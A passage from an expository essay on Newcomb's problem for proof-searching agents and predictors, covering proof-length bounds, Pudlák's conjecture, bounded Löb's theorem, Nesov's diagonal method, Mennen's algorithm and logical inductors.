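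In the finite version, the consistency of PA was enough for this agent, so it could have reasoned in PA+1. With oracles, it needs the consistency of PA+Π1, which no PA+n can prove. PA+Π1 includes PA+n for every n, so an agent that could prove PA+Π1 consistent could also prove its own system consistent. PA+Π1 can't prove its own consistency either. Kolmakov and Beklemishev explain that the usual proof of Gödel's second theorem still works when all true Πn statements are axioms.

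The predictor in the second case needs more of the soundness schema. It has to know that PA+Π1 is right about what the agent does, and statements about that agent's action are not propositional combinations of Π1 statements. The schema covers these statements because it includes a soundness axiom for every formula of arithmetic.

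## When both sides have limited time

An oracle answers at once, so proof length and running time don't matter. A more realistic model limits both programs' proof searches. LaVictoire mentions a version in which one program has a much higher limit than the other, but does not work it out. In this version, the program with the stronger axioms searches ZFC proofs of at most N symbols, and the other searches PA proofs of at most M symbols, where M is much larger than N. Both programs then halt on an ordinary computer, in principle.

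The earlier arguments often needed only some finite proof to exist. Now each proof has to fit within a limit, and each search takes time. We therefore have to estimate the length of a proof built from an execution trace, the time it takes to search all proofs up to a given length, and the length of the shortest proof that reasons about a program without running it.

### The length of a trace proof

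LaVictoire assumed that a run of t steps has a PA proof whose length is a fixed multiple of t. A reader objected that writing out the memory can take about t² symbols, and was also unsure how many lines of proof are needed to get from one step to the next. The reader still expected the total length to be polynomial, meaning at most some fixed power of t.

A theorem in Pudlák's *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998) confirms this guess. Its proof encodes the run as a string of 0s and 1s. The string records a correct run if each of certain small groups of bits matches one of a few permitted patterns. The number of groups is polynomial in t, and each check has a short proof even in Robinson arithmetic, which lacks PA's induction axioms.

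The correction matters only to a predictor that limits proof length, since one that searches PA proofs of any length eventually reaches the trace proof. Suppose a program takes a million steps, and someone sets the limit M at ten million symbols, assuming that ten symbols per step are enough. If the trace proof has 10^12 symbols, the predictor may stop long before reaching it. The agent then can't use the trace to show that its one-boxing fills the box.

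The t² figure is a worst case, though. A program that searches for proofs reuses the same memory for each string, so its memory grows like a power of N while its running time grows like b^N, where b is the number of symbols in the alphabet. Its trace proof is therefore closer to b^N symbols long than to b^(2N), and a limit of b^(10N) leaves ample room for large N.

### Running the predictor or searching for the proof

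To compare computing times, suppose the predictor checks every string of 20 symbols from a two-symbol alphabet. No interesting ZFC proof is that short, so the example only illustrates how those times grow. To learn what the predictor will return, the agent can either run it or search for a PA proof of the answer.

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Strings that the predictor checks | 2^20 = 1,048,576 |
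| Length of the trace proof, at one symbol or more per string | at least 1,048,576 symbols |
| Strings that a blind search checks before it reaches the trace proof | about 2^1,048,576, a number with 315,653 digits |
| Steps in a run of the predictor, at 1,000 steps per string | about 1 billion |

A laptop can run the predictor in a second or so. No computer could get through a noticeable part of the blind search.

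The blind search wastes time because the agent could simply write down the proof it is looking for. A better agent runs the predictor first, adds the result (say, Ω()=2) to its axioms, and then searches only short proofs. Like LaVictoire's agent, it takes both boxes, because the payoffs follow from the added fact and the source code of U(). The predictor can still predict this with a short ZFC proof. The added fact is already a theorem of PA, so adding it cannot make the agent's system inconsistent if PA is consistent. This agent needs little more time than the predictor, so it loses even without an astronomical gap in computing power.

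An agent that trusts its predictor needs stronger axioms only if the predictor relies on proofs. A predictor with enough time to run the agent doesn't need to search for proofs about it. It just copies the agent's output, and any agent can prove from the source code that the copy will be right.

Nobody has proved that a search must try every string. A program can check a given proof in polynomial time, so the question "does this statement have a proof of at most n symbols?" belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P = NP, every such problem can also be solved quickly, and a program could find proofs in time polynomial in their length. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) still treated P versus NP as unsolved in late November 2026. That same week, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic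 analogue of P ≠ NP. Researchers have regarded it as a warm-up to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how long some NP problems take, no longer supports the exponential figure, because OpenAI's models proved it false, as Moon reported in October in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026).

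### Short proofs about large numbers

If we prove something about a program without running it, the proof can include N in about log N symbols, as LaVictoire's lemma does. PA's induction axioms often make such proofs possible. If 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, induction lets us conclude that every number has it without checking each one.

A system without the relevant induction axiom could prove the property for n by applying the passing step n times. Pudlák shows that a proof of about (log n)² symbols is enough. The shorter proof replaces the property with a stronger one that addition and multiplication also preserve, then builds n from its binary digits. For n equal to a trillion, log n is about 40, so the proof needs a fixed multiple of 1,600 symbols instead of a trillion applications of the passing step.

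### How much shorter stronger axioms can make a proof

Longer proofs can sometimes make up for missing axioms. A predictor that uses only PA can predict an agent that reasons in ZFC if the predictor's limit on proof length is high enough to include a step-by-step trace of the agent's computation. But PA cannot prove its own consistency with a proof of any length.

When both systems prove a statement, the weaker one may need a far longer proof. First-order arithmetic, of which PA is the standard form, covers only numbers; second-order arithmetic also covers sets of numbers, and so on. Gödel claimed in 1936 that moving up one level shortens some proofs so much that no computable function bounds the reduction.

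Gödel measured length by the number of steps in a proof and never published a proof of his claim. In *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Buss credits Mostowski (1952) and Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971) with proofs for length measured in symbols. The first publicly known proof for steps appeared in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994). Steps are harder to handle because a proof with few steps can contain enormous formulas, so one can't list all the proofs with a given number of steps.

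Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's argument, which Pudlák reproduces, is short. Let α be the statement that PA is consistent. Suppose there were a computable function f such that any theorem of PA with a proof of n symbols in PA+α had a proof of at most f(n) symbols in PA. Then one could decide which statements follow from PA with the false axiom "not α":

1. PA with "not α" proves φ exactly when PA proves "α or φ".
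2. In PA+α, "α or φ" has a proof only a little longer than the statement itself, because α is an axiom. Call its length m.
3. So if PA proves "α or φ" at all, it does so within f(m) symbols.
4. One can check all PA proofs of that length and learn the answer.

No program can decide what follows from PA plus "not α", because that system is consistent and contains enough arithmetic to describe every program, so f does not exist. The same argument works for any proper extension of PA.

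For programs with limits, this means that no computable rule for choosing M, even one that makes M far larger than b^(10N), guarantees that a search of PA proofs up to M finds every theorem of PA that a search of ZFC proofs up to N finds. The programs in Newcomb's problem are less affected because their running times are known. A program's trace gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest PA proof of its output, however short the ZFC proof is.

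### Proving that there is no short contradiction

To trust a predictor, an agent needs more than the predictor's outputs. It has to show that the predictor won't stop at a faulty proof. In the finite version, the agent only has to rule out proofs of a contradiction up to some length. PA can do this for itself and, if ZFC is consistent, for ZFC too. The crude method is to check every candidate proof. Even a very weak system can do this, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length, as Freund and Pakhomov point out in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017).

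A system can rule out its own short contradictions with a much shorter proof. In 1979, Harvey Friedman proved a lower bound of n^ε symbols on the length of such a proof, using a Gödel-like sentence that amounts to "I have no proof of at most n symbols". He asked whether polynomial length is enough. Pudlák showed that it is for a broad class of systems, including PA and ZFC, as he recounts in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016).

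Pudlák's method relies on the fact that a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity. PA can define truth for formulas up to a given complexity, though not for all its formulas at once. It can then prove that the axioms up to that complexity are true and that each rule preserves truth. From this, PA can prove line by line that an arbitrary short proof contains only true formulas, so none of its lines is "0 = 1". Each part of the argument takes polynomially many symbols. For systems with finitely many axioms, and a rule that lets a proof name an object once it has shown that one exists, the best bounds are close. The shortest proof has at least about n/(log n)² symbols and at most a fixed multiple of n.

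Programs with limited time can even use inconsistent axioms if every proof of a contradiction is too long for them to find. Pudlák describes an example that goes back to work by Rohit Parikh in 1971. It adds a new property to arithmetic, with axioms that 0 has the property, that n + 1 has it whenever n does, and that a certain gigantic number lacks it. These axioms are plainly inconsistent, but if the number is a tall enough stack of exponents, no one could ever write out a proof of the contradiction. A proof search with a realistic limit would run just as it would with consistent axioms.

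### The missing axiom as a missing proof

An axiom that ZFC is consistent would let an agent that reasons in PA trust a predictor with both advantages. When both sides have limits, the agent needs much less. Let L be b^(10N), and give the agent the axiom "ZFC has no contradiction within L symbols". It can now argue as follows:

1. Suppose A()=1. The trace gives a ZFC proof of A()=1 with at most L/3 symbols, if N is large.
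2. The predictor tries shorter proofs first, so a ZFC proof of A()=2 that came earlier would be no longer than this.
3. The two proofs together would yield a contradiction within L symbols, which the axiom excludes.
4. So the predictor finds the proof of A()=1 first and fills the box.

The agent therefore one-boxes and receives $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the new axiom is already a theorem of PA. But the proof is too long for the agent, since by Friedman's bound it takes at least L^ε symbols.

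A higher limit does not help the agent, because the agent's run gets longer too. If b is 2, each symbol added to N multiplies L by 1,024. A designer with more time could prove the statement once and supply it as an axiom. The agent could then use it in about log L symbols.

If the predictor also reasoned in PA, the designer could use Pudlák's method, and the proof would need a number of symbols polynomial in L. The agent can even prove, in about log L symbols, that such a proof exists, because either PA is inconsistent and proves everything, or it is consistent and a proof in PA can check all the candidates. But Löb's theorem blocks the agent from inferring the statement itself from "PA proves this statement".

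### Trusting a system with the same theorems

An agent can gain from shorter proofs without any new theorems about sets. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) is an example. It extends ZFC with classes, which are collections that may be too large to be sets. GB proves exactly the same statements about sets as ZFC, so it cannot prove that ZFC is consistent.

GB can nevertheless rule out contradictions in ZFC up to very great lengths. Let 2_n denote an exponential tower of n twos, so that 2_4 is 65,536 and 2_5 is 2^65,536. Using a lemma by Robert Solovay, Pudlák shows that GB can prove, in a number of symbols polynomial in n, that ZFC has no contradiction within 2_n symbols. ZFC needs at least (2_n)^ε symbols to prove the same statement.

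Neither Pudlák nor LaVictoire applies this to Newcomb's problem, but the consequence is easy to derive. Let the agent search GB proofs of at most N symbols while the predictor searches ZFC proofs of up to L symbols. If N is 1,000 and b is 2, L is 2^10,000, which is less than 2_5. As N grows, a stack of only a few more twos still exceeds L, so the proof that ZFC has no contradiction within L symbols soon fits within the agent's limit. The agent can then complete the argument above without help from a designer. If GB is consistent, the agent one-boxes and receives $1,000,000.

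An agent that reasons in ZFC with the same limit can't use this argument, although it has the same theorems about sets and numbers. When both sides have limits, an agent can therefore trust a predictor even if the agent's axioms don't prove that the predictor's system is sound, or even consistent. It needs only a short proof that any proof of a contradiction in that system would be too long to matter.

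### Pudlák's conjecture

No one knows how many symbols the designer needs when the predictor's axioms are stronger than PA. Checking all the candidates takes exponentially many, but Friedman's lower bound is only L^ε. Pudlák conjectures that the number needed is more than polynomial whenever the stronger system proves that the weaker one is consistent, as ZFC does for PA.

Pudlák supports the conjecture by showing what would follow if every system had polynomial-length proofs for the next step of the ladder. PA could prove that PA+1 has no short contradictions, and PA+1 could prove the same about PA+2. These proofs combine into a polynomial-length proof in PA about PA+2, and the same holds for any fixed number of steps. Each system could then use polynomial-length proofs to rule out contradictions up to any given length in much stronger systems.

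Extra strength alone does not make verification proofs long. Pudlák reports a theorem by Pavel Hrubeš that certain systems can be extended with true axioms they can't prove, and the original system still has polynomial-length proofs that the extended one contains no short contradiction. Freund and Pakhomov give a more natural example using slow consistency, a weakened form of the statement that PA is consistent. PA can't prove slow consistency, but it has polynomial-length proofs that PA with slow consistency added contains no short contradiction.

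A proof of the conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, settling one of the hardest questions in computer science. If ZFC has a contradiction within n symbols, writing it out demonstrates this. The conjecture says that PA has no comparably short proof that there is none. If NP = coNP, then wherever "yes" answers have short proofs, "no" answers have them too. Pudlák shows that some system would then have polynomial-length proofs, for every consistent system, that it has no contradiction within n symbols. Proving the conjecture would therefore prove NP ≠ coNP, which implies P ≠ NP.

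Even short verifications might be hard to find. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* also states a weaker conjecture, that no method constructs them in polynomial time. A program can list PA's verifications of PA+1, one for each length. But the paper also shows, without relying on any conjecture, that PA+1 can't prove that all the verifications on such a list are correct, because it would then prove its own consistency. An agent confined to PA+1 would have to check them one length at a time.

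Chow considers a sceptic who accepts only a weak system and wonders whether to look for a contradiction in PA. If the conjecture is true, any proof one could show her would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so she might reasonably keep looking. For example, if ruling out contradictions of up to n symbols took a proof of n² symbols, a proof of 10^12 symbols could rule out contradictions of up to a million symbols. The conjecture implies that no fixed power of n is enough for every n.

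### Monroe's results on verifying a stronger system

In *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, Monroe (2026) asks which true axioms φ one can add to a system S so that S still has polynomial-length proofs that S+φ cannot derive a contradiction in n symbols or fewer. S can stand for the agent's axioms and S+φ for the predictor's.

Monroe proves that verification takes little computation if the weak system Elementary Arithmetic proves "if S is consistent, so is S+φ", because φ then provably adds no risk of contradiction. The theorem applies to systems that have finitely many axioms and can encode finite sequences, so it doesn't directly cover PA or ZFC, which both have infinitely many axioms. A predictor whose axioms prove S consistent also never meets the condition, since it could combine the two statements to prove its own consistency.

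The other theorem concerns the busy beaver numbers. The k-th is the longest time that a halting Turing machine with k states can run, so anyone who knows it can tell whether a k-state machine ever halts by running it for that long. For large k, one of these machines searches for a contradiction in S+φ, so the number is enough to decide whether S+φ is consistent. Monroe proves that if S lacks polynomial-length verifications for some true axiom φ, it also lacks them for a very weak arithmetic with the k-th busy beaver number as an axiom, for every large enough k. So if some predictor with true axioms has no polynomial-length verifications, neither does a predictor whose axioms are this weak arithmetic and one such number.

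Nobody has proved that such a φ exists, and a proof would again imply NP ≠ coNP. Monroe shows that if Pudlák's conjecture holds, every true φ for which S+φ proves S consistent is hard to verify. A designer working in S would then need more than polynomial resources for every such predictor.

Monroe's own conjecture, Higher Relative Consistency, says that the sufficient condition is also necessary, so verification would be easy only if Elementary Arithmetic could prove that the extra axiom is safe. A related conjecture, Kolmogorov Hardness, applies the same criterion to axioms stating that a particular string is random, meaning that no program much shorter than the string prints it. If this conjecture holds, verification is hard for all but finitely many such strings. A predictor could then be hard to verify merely because it knows that one particular string is random and the agent cannot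 prove it.

Refuting any of these conjectures would not help the proof-search agent, because Friedman's bound already puts the verification beyond the agent's limit. The conjectures concern how much work the verification would take for a designer, or for an agent whose own run is short. A PA proof of quadratic length that rules out ZFC contradictions of up to a million symbols would fill about a terabyte, while checking every candidate would require going through more than 2^1,000,000 strings.

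### Comparing the models

The three models become harder to reason about as they get closer to a real computer, from the oracle model to the model with two limits. In all three, a statement counts only if a program has proved it, whereas logical inductors also assign probabilities to unproved statements.

| Model | What it idealises | What one can prove in it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search with a limit, one without | One program has as much time as it turns out to need. | Both of LaVictoire's results, for large N. The trace proof only has to exist. | The length of the trace proof, and the roughly b^(b^N) strings that a blind search checks before finding it |
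| Two oracles | Both programs get instant answers about infinitely many proofs. | The same two results, without counting symbols. The agent that trusts its predictor needs ZFC to be sound, where the finite versions need only consistency. | All costs in time and length, and with them the difference between running a program and searching for a proof of its output |
| Two searches with limits | Both programs finish searches that would outlast any real computer. | The same two results, if M leaves room for the trace proof. An agent can also trust a predictor after excluding only short contradictions. | How large N has to be, and how much a cleverer search would save |

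## Deciding before the predictor has been simulated

The simulating agent in LaVictoire's second case earns $1,000, while a program that returns 1 without searching earns $1,000,000. Extra computing power hurts the agent only if it uses that power before choosing. The earliest proposed fixes therefore have the agent choose while its reasoning is still short enough for the predictor to follow.

### Proofs that refer to their own length

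A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post asked what would happen if the agent proved that acting on any proof longer than some limit leads to only $1,000. The commenter imagined proofs that use their own length as a premise. The agent and the predictor could then both show that acting on a long proof leads to $1,000 or nothing, and the agent would choose a shorter proof that leads to $1,000,000.

Slepnev's agent might prove that long proofs cost it money, but it couldn't use that theorem. The agent acts only on theorems of the form "A()=a → U()=u", and this one is about how the agent arrives at its action. So the search continues to its limit, and the agent takes both boxes.

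One participant pointed out that finding long proofs does no harm until the agent acts on them. An agent could find them, ignore them because of the earlier theorem, and earn the million, but it would need a rule for deciding which proofs to act on. Slepnev replied that he would like a decision theory that does this automatically when needed, but his formalisation doesn't.

The difficulty arises because the response of a predictor with limited time depends on how the program reaches its choice as well as on the choice itself. Suppose a program runs a trillion-step calculation that has no shortcut and one-boxes if the result is even, which it is. A predictor with a low time limit can't prove that the program one-boxes, so it leaves the box empty and the program gets $0. The program that always returns 1 makes the same choice and gets $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to defenders of two-boxing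 that the predictor responds only to the choice, however the agent reaches it. Here, that is true only if the predictor can follow how the agent reaches it.

A reader compared this requirement to a game that rewards agents for picking options in alphabetical order. An agent that chooses by comparing payoffs can win that game only by setting the comparison aside. The predictor requires less, since an agent can compare payoffs and still keep its reasoning short.

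Another reader proposed an agent that looks for copies of itself in the payoff program. The agent tries to prove that each program called by U() returns the same value as A(). Where it succeeds, it replaces the call with the action under consideration, then compares the results for each action. If it proved Ω()=A(), it would calculate $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, even if it could also simulate the predictor. Slepnev answered that this amounts to an earlier idea of his, in which the agent finds a function U′ such that U() provably equals U′(A()) and then maximises U′. Many functions meet that condition, and with an unlucky search order the agent first finds the one that returns $1,000 for every action. It then two-boxes, which makes U()=U′(A()) true.

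### Nesov's diagonal method

Vladimir Nesov suggested that the agent decide quickly, using a small fraction of its resources, so that the predictor has a chance to work out what the agent will do. Slepnev thought this might one day solve the problem but didn't know how to formalise it in general. Nesov sketched a way to do so in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012).

The sketch relies on a "diagonal step", in which an agent checks whether something predicts its action and, if so, does the opposite. The defiant program D() does this to the predictor and ends up with $0. Nesov's agent does it to its own proofs. If it finds a proof about its own action within a fixed number of steps, it acts contrary to that proof. This would make the proved statement false, so an agent with a sound formal system finds no such proof in those steps and never has to act this way. Slepnev's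 rule of "playing chicken with the universe" has the same effect for an agent with a halting oracle. Nesov's finite version runs on an ordinary computer, but the designer has to know how many steps must be free of such proofs.

Suppose the predictor copies A() and the useful proofs about both actions have at most L symbols. Suppose there were also a spurious proof, no longer than L symbols, that one-boxing yields $0. Combining it with the proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 would prove that the agent does not one-box, in at most a little over 2L symbols. An agent that protects its search up to that length would find this combined proof and one-box anyway, making the proof's conclusion false. A sound system therefore doesn't contain the spurious proof. This protection requires searching proofs about twice as long, which roughly squares the number of steps in a blind search.

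A reader objected that the number of protected steps is part of the agent's source code, so raising it may lengthen the proofs about the agent and increase L. Nesov agreed that this could happen, though not in the example, where the proofs don't involve analyzing A(). In other cases, a proof that quotes the agent's source code could always be slightly too long for the search, because a blind search of M steps reaches proofs of about log M symbols, and writing M out in full also takes about log M digits. Writing M compactly, for example as 2^2000, avoids this.

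Nesov applies the method to a weak predictor by assuming the one-sided kind, which fills the box only if it proves that the agent one-boxes. This time the agent tries to prevent an early proof of the prediction, rather than of its own action. If the agent proves within the protected steps that the box is full, it takes both boxes. The predictor would then have proved something false, so if both formal systems are sound, the agent finds no such proof in those steps.

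The agent may still be able to prove "if I one-box, the box is full", which is what it needs. Someone who hasn't decided what to write on a page still knows that a photocopy will show whatever they write. Similarly, the agent can be unable to work out the prediction until it assumes a particular action of its own. Nesov suggests that controlling an event may mean being able to predict it given one's action but not otherwise.

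The sketch can be written as a program:

```
A():
  for each PA proof of at most N symbols, shortest first:
    if it proves "Ω()=1", return 2
    if it proves "A()=1 → Ω()=1", return 1
  return 2
```

Slepnev asked whether the predictor would just foresee two-boxing. Wei Dai argued further that if Ω() returns 1, its execution trace gives a proof of this, and an agent that goes through all proofs up to a sufficient length must find it. Dai didn't see how the diagonal step could prevent that, unless it kept the predictor from returning 1. The objection is correct for an agent that completes its search before acting. Such an agent would take both boxes whenever the opaque box was full, so a predictor with a consistent system would leave that box empty.

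Nesov replied that the agent finds the conditional proof early and acts on it, long before it could simulate the predictor. But this reply assumes that a short conditional proof exists. To prove that one-boxing leads to a full box, the agent has to show that the run in which it one-boxes is short enough for the predictor to follow. That run is short only if the agent finds this same proof early. Nesov left this as an open problem.

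Dai also asked how the agent should know which parts of the world to make unpredictable. Nesov answered that the post didn't propose a complete decision algorithm, and that it might be good to treat all events this way if they stay predictable given the agent's action.

### Löb's theorem with limits on proof length

Circular situations like this one are where Löb's theorem applies, but the original theorem says nothing about how long the proofs are. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version with limits. Write □_n φ for "φ has a proof of at most n symbols". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If the formal system proves

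for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

then it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

How fast f must grow depends on how much longer the system's symbol-by-symbol verification of a proof is than the proof itself. Critch expects it to be longer by a constant factor for realistic theorem provers. In that case f only has to outgrow log k, which is roughly the number of symbols needed to write k down. For example, if k is 10^100, which has 333 binary digits, a suitable f(k) would be (log k)², or about 110,000.

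The proof uses a sentence ψ(k) that refers to itself: "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". Here g grows faster than log k but more slowly than f.

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
2. The system can verify that proof. For large k, this takes far fewer than f(k) symbols.
3. The proof of ψ(k) and its verification together give a proof of p(k) within f(k) symbols.
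4. By the assumption of the theorem, p(k) follows.
5. Steps 1 to 4 prove ψ(k) for every large k, and their length does not depend on k. Substituting a particular k therefore gives a proof of ψ(k) with about log k symbols, fewer than g(k).
6. So the supposition in step 1 is true, and p(k) follows.

Critch's example is a FairBot that looks only for proofs of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates. For large k, two copies cooperate with each other, just as FairBots without a limit do, even though each seems to wait for the other until both searches run out. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and all of them first gave the wrong answer, as did Critch.

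Any two FairBots with large enough search limits cooperate, even if one limit is far higher, provided each extends its search somewhat according to the length of its opponent's code. Having the higher limit doesn't hurt the stronger program, because it cooperates once it finds a proof that the other cooperates and never looks for a way to gain by defecting.

Critch's theorem also answers the question Nesov left open, at least for the program above and a one-sided predictor. Neither Nesov nor Critch gives the following argument. Suppose the predictor searches proofs of at most b^(10j) symbols, where b is the size of the alphabet. For large j, a proof of that length can contain the trace of a run that reads every proof of up to j symbols. The agent's limit N can be far higher than the predictor's, provided N has a short expression in terms of j. Let X be the statement "A()=1 → Ω()=1".

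1. Suppose PA proves X within j symbols.
2. The agent then stops by the time it has read the proofs of up to j symbols.
3. If it returns 1, the trace of its run fits within the predictor's limit, so the predictor fills the box and X is true.
4. If it returns 2, X is true because its premise is false.
5. PA can carry out this argument for every large j, so it proves "if X has a proof of at most j symbols, then X".
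6. By Critch's theorem, PA proves X for every large j, and each such proof needs only about log j symbols.

The agent therefore finds a proof of X early and one-boxes. It could two-box only if it first found a proof that the box is full, which would require the predictor's system to be inconsistent. So the agent earns $1,000,000 from a predictor it has enough computing power to simulate. The long proof Dai described exists, but the agent returns before reaching it.

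This agent succeeds because its designer knew which proof it should act on. A general agent has to work out for itself when to stop thinking. Suppose, for example, that another game pays $1,000,000 at once, or $2,000,000 for the factors of a long number. An agent that acts on the first proof that it can get $1,000,000 would never start factoring.

### Mennen's algorithm

Alex Mennen proposed an algorithm that chooses using a "logical uncertainty engine", a component that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not proved. The algorithm compares the payoffs it expects given each action. It must do this early enough for the predictor to simulate the comparison. Mennen intended the algorithm as a minimal solution that behaves correctly for good reasons, not a final, general one.

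A reader doubted that the algorithm always one-boxes when the predictor has stronger axioms, even if the engine considers those axioms probably consistent. The agent might treat its own two-boxing as evidence that the axioms are inconsistent. Mennen conceded that he couldn't prove this wouldn't happen, and said the problem looked more serious than he had first thought.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the engine gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent, in which case the agent two-boxes half the time and the box is full anyway. If the axioms are consistent, the prediction is correct. The expected payoff of two-boxing then depends on how sure the agent is that it will one-box in the consistent case:

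| Probability of two-boxing if the axioms are consistent | Probability that the axioms are inconsistent, given two-boxing | Expected payoff given two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 33% | about $335,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 99.98% | about $1,000,800 |

One-boxing yields $1,000,000 in either case. The agent in the upper row one-boxes. The agent in the lower row is so sure it will one-box that it can hardly imagine two-boxing unless the axioms have failed, so two-boxing looks better to it.

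Mennen similarly concluded that the algorithm seems to behave reasonably only if the agent does not trust itself too much. He thought this would have terrible consequences in problems with several decisions in sequence, where an agent has to rely on its own later choices. He wanted to replace the conditional expectation with something "more of a counterfactual nature", but had no coherent way to specify it.

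Simply deciding early also fails if the task requires the long computation. Mennen considered a variant in which the agent must also output a correct simulation of the predictor. The agent would have to divide its output into parts, choose boxes early, and compute the rest later. It would need a rule of thumb for which divisions to consider and how much computing power to spend on each. If it also had to prove in advance that its simulation would be correct, it would again run into the problem of trusting itself. Mennen suggested handing the simulation to a subroutine that is easier to reason about. He had no good answer to another variant, in which the simulation serves as a key.

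### Early enough and late enough

*Predictable Exploration* describes the general aim as making each decision at the earliest stage where the agent can do so sensibly, but adds that it isn't clear what "sensibly" should mean. A comment on the post notes that deciding early has an advantage, because an agent that decides early can still choose to postpone, while one that decides late can't make its decision earlier.

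Another commenter on the post argues that an agent that reasons by proof probably can't find the right stage. In the commenter's example, the predictor is one-sided, reasons in PA+1 and has time T1, while the agent reasons in PA and has a far longer time, T2. If the agent ran only for a time T0, much shorter than T1 but long enough to find interesting proofs, it would one-box and earn the million, as agents with short searches do against one-sided predictors. The commenter saw no way for such a short search to choose a policy that stops early in this problem and runs longer in problems where that helps.

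Ideally, the agent would reason as follows. "If I stop now and one-box, the predictor can prove it, and I get $1,000,000. If I go on thinking, the predictor won't be able to prove what I do, and I get at most the small prize. So I should stop now." This reasoning has to take place at a proof length that meets two conditions:

- It is early enough that the agent can prove that the predictor would still be able to prove its action.
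- It is late enough that the agent can see that the predictor reaches no false conclusions in the time it has.

The agent needs the second condition because it compares stopping with waiting. If the predictor might wrongly prove that the agent one-boxes, an agent that waited and took both boxes might get $1,001,000. The agent has to rule this out before it can conclude that waiting costs money. Nesov's agent doesn't need this condition, but only because it never considers what would happen if it waited.

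The commenter thinks it "very unlikely" that any proof length meets both conditions, citing bounded versions of Löb's theorem but not explaining the connection. Critch's theorem suggests an explanation. Let p be "the agent one-boxes" and let K be the length of the longest proof that the predictor can find. Trusting the predictor involves proving "if p has a proof of at most K symbols, then p". If PA had a general argument for this that worked for every large K, then by Critch's theorem PA would prove p itself in about log K symbols, and the agent would learn that it one-boxes while still deciding. The usual spurious proof about two-boxing would follow, and PA would be inconsistent.

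The agent could instead check one particular K. This amounts to showing that the predictor's system has no contradiction within about K symbols, which takes a proof of at least K^ε symbols by Friedman's bound on proof lengths. But a blind search through proofs of ℓ symbols takes about b^ℓ steps, and if the predictor relies on the trace of that search, the trace has to fit within K. If K is 10^12, b is 2 and ε is 1/2, the search must stop at proofs of about 40 symbols for its trace to fit, but it must reach proofs of about a million symbols to find the one it needs, and this gap widens as K grows.

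The two conditions may sometimes be compatible. An agent that wrote out the verification directly, instead of searching blindly for it, might need only somewhat more than K^ε steps. Its trace could then fit within K, and nobody has ruled this out for the commenter's case. Pudlák's conjecture, which is unproved, would rule it out for large K if true, because PA's verification of PA+1 would be too long for the predictor to follow.

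Assuming that its own system has no short contradiction would not help the agent much. Monroe shows that when a system has polynomial-length proofs of this assumption, as PA does, the assumption doesn't make a hard verification of a stronger system easy. If the verification has polynomial-length proofs that use the assumption, it also has polynomial-length proofs without it.

The argument also applies only to agents that need a proof before they trust a predictor. According to the same comment, a suitable stage should exist for agents that reason with probabilities, because they can gain limited trust in a stronger system without proving it sound.

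## Agents that reason with probabilities

A proof-search agent relies only on statements it has proved, so it can't be 99 percent sure that a predictor is reliable. Mathematicians often hold such beliefs about unproved conjectures, but standard probability theory doesn't allow them. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because every statement implies every mathematical truth. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would therefore have to be certain of the digit without calculating it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give this example in *Logical Induction* and describe an algorithm that can be unsure of such facts and becomes more accurate the longer it runs. They call any algorithm of this kind a logical inductor.

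### A market in mathematical statements

A logical inductor works like a stock market. Each statement φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n, written P_n(φ), is the inductor's probability for φ on that day. A theorem prover slowly outputs proved statements. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n symbols.

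Traders are programs that read the prices each day and place orders. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. Once the theorem prover output the statement, every further share would bring a certain profit of 50 cents. The trader would have risked only what it spent before that day, and its profit would grow without limit, so it would "exploit" the market. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that cannot be exploited by any trader that computes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

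To find such prices, the algorithm simulates more and more traders, gives each a budget and merges them into one. It then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, so its total gain stays below $1. These prices exist because each trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. So a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 cents does neither at some price in between.

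Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from such reasoning. They designed logical inductors to be computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten properties follow from these two.

### Trust without proof

An inductor can reach high confidence in a theorem long before anyone could prove it. Let φ_1, φ_2 and so on be theorems that a program can write out quickly, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price P_n(φ_n) approaches 1. If it fell below 99 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and repeat, making at least a cent each time. They compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of his others.

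The same result lets an inductor based on PA rely on ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove "ZFC has no contradiction within L symbols" for each L by checking every ZFC proof of up to L symbols. These statements are easy to write down, so their prices approach $1 however fast L grows as a computable function of n. By Friedman's bound, a proof-search agent would have to find a proof of at least L^ε symbols, but the inductor doesn't have to wait for that proof.

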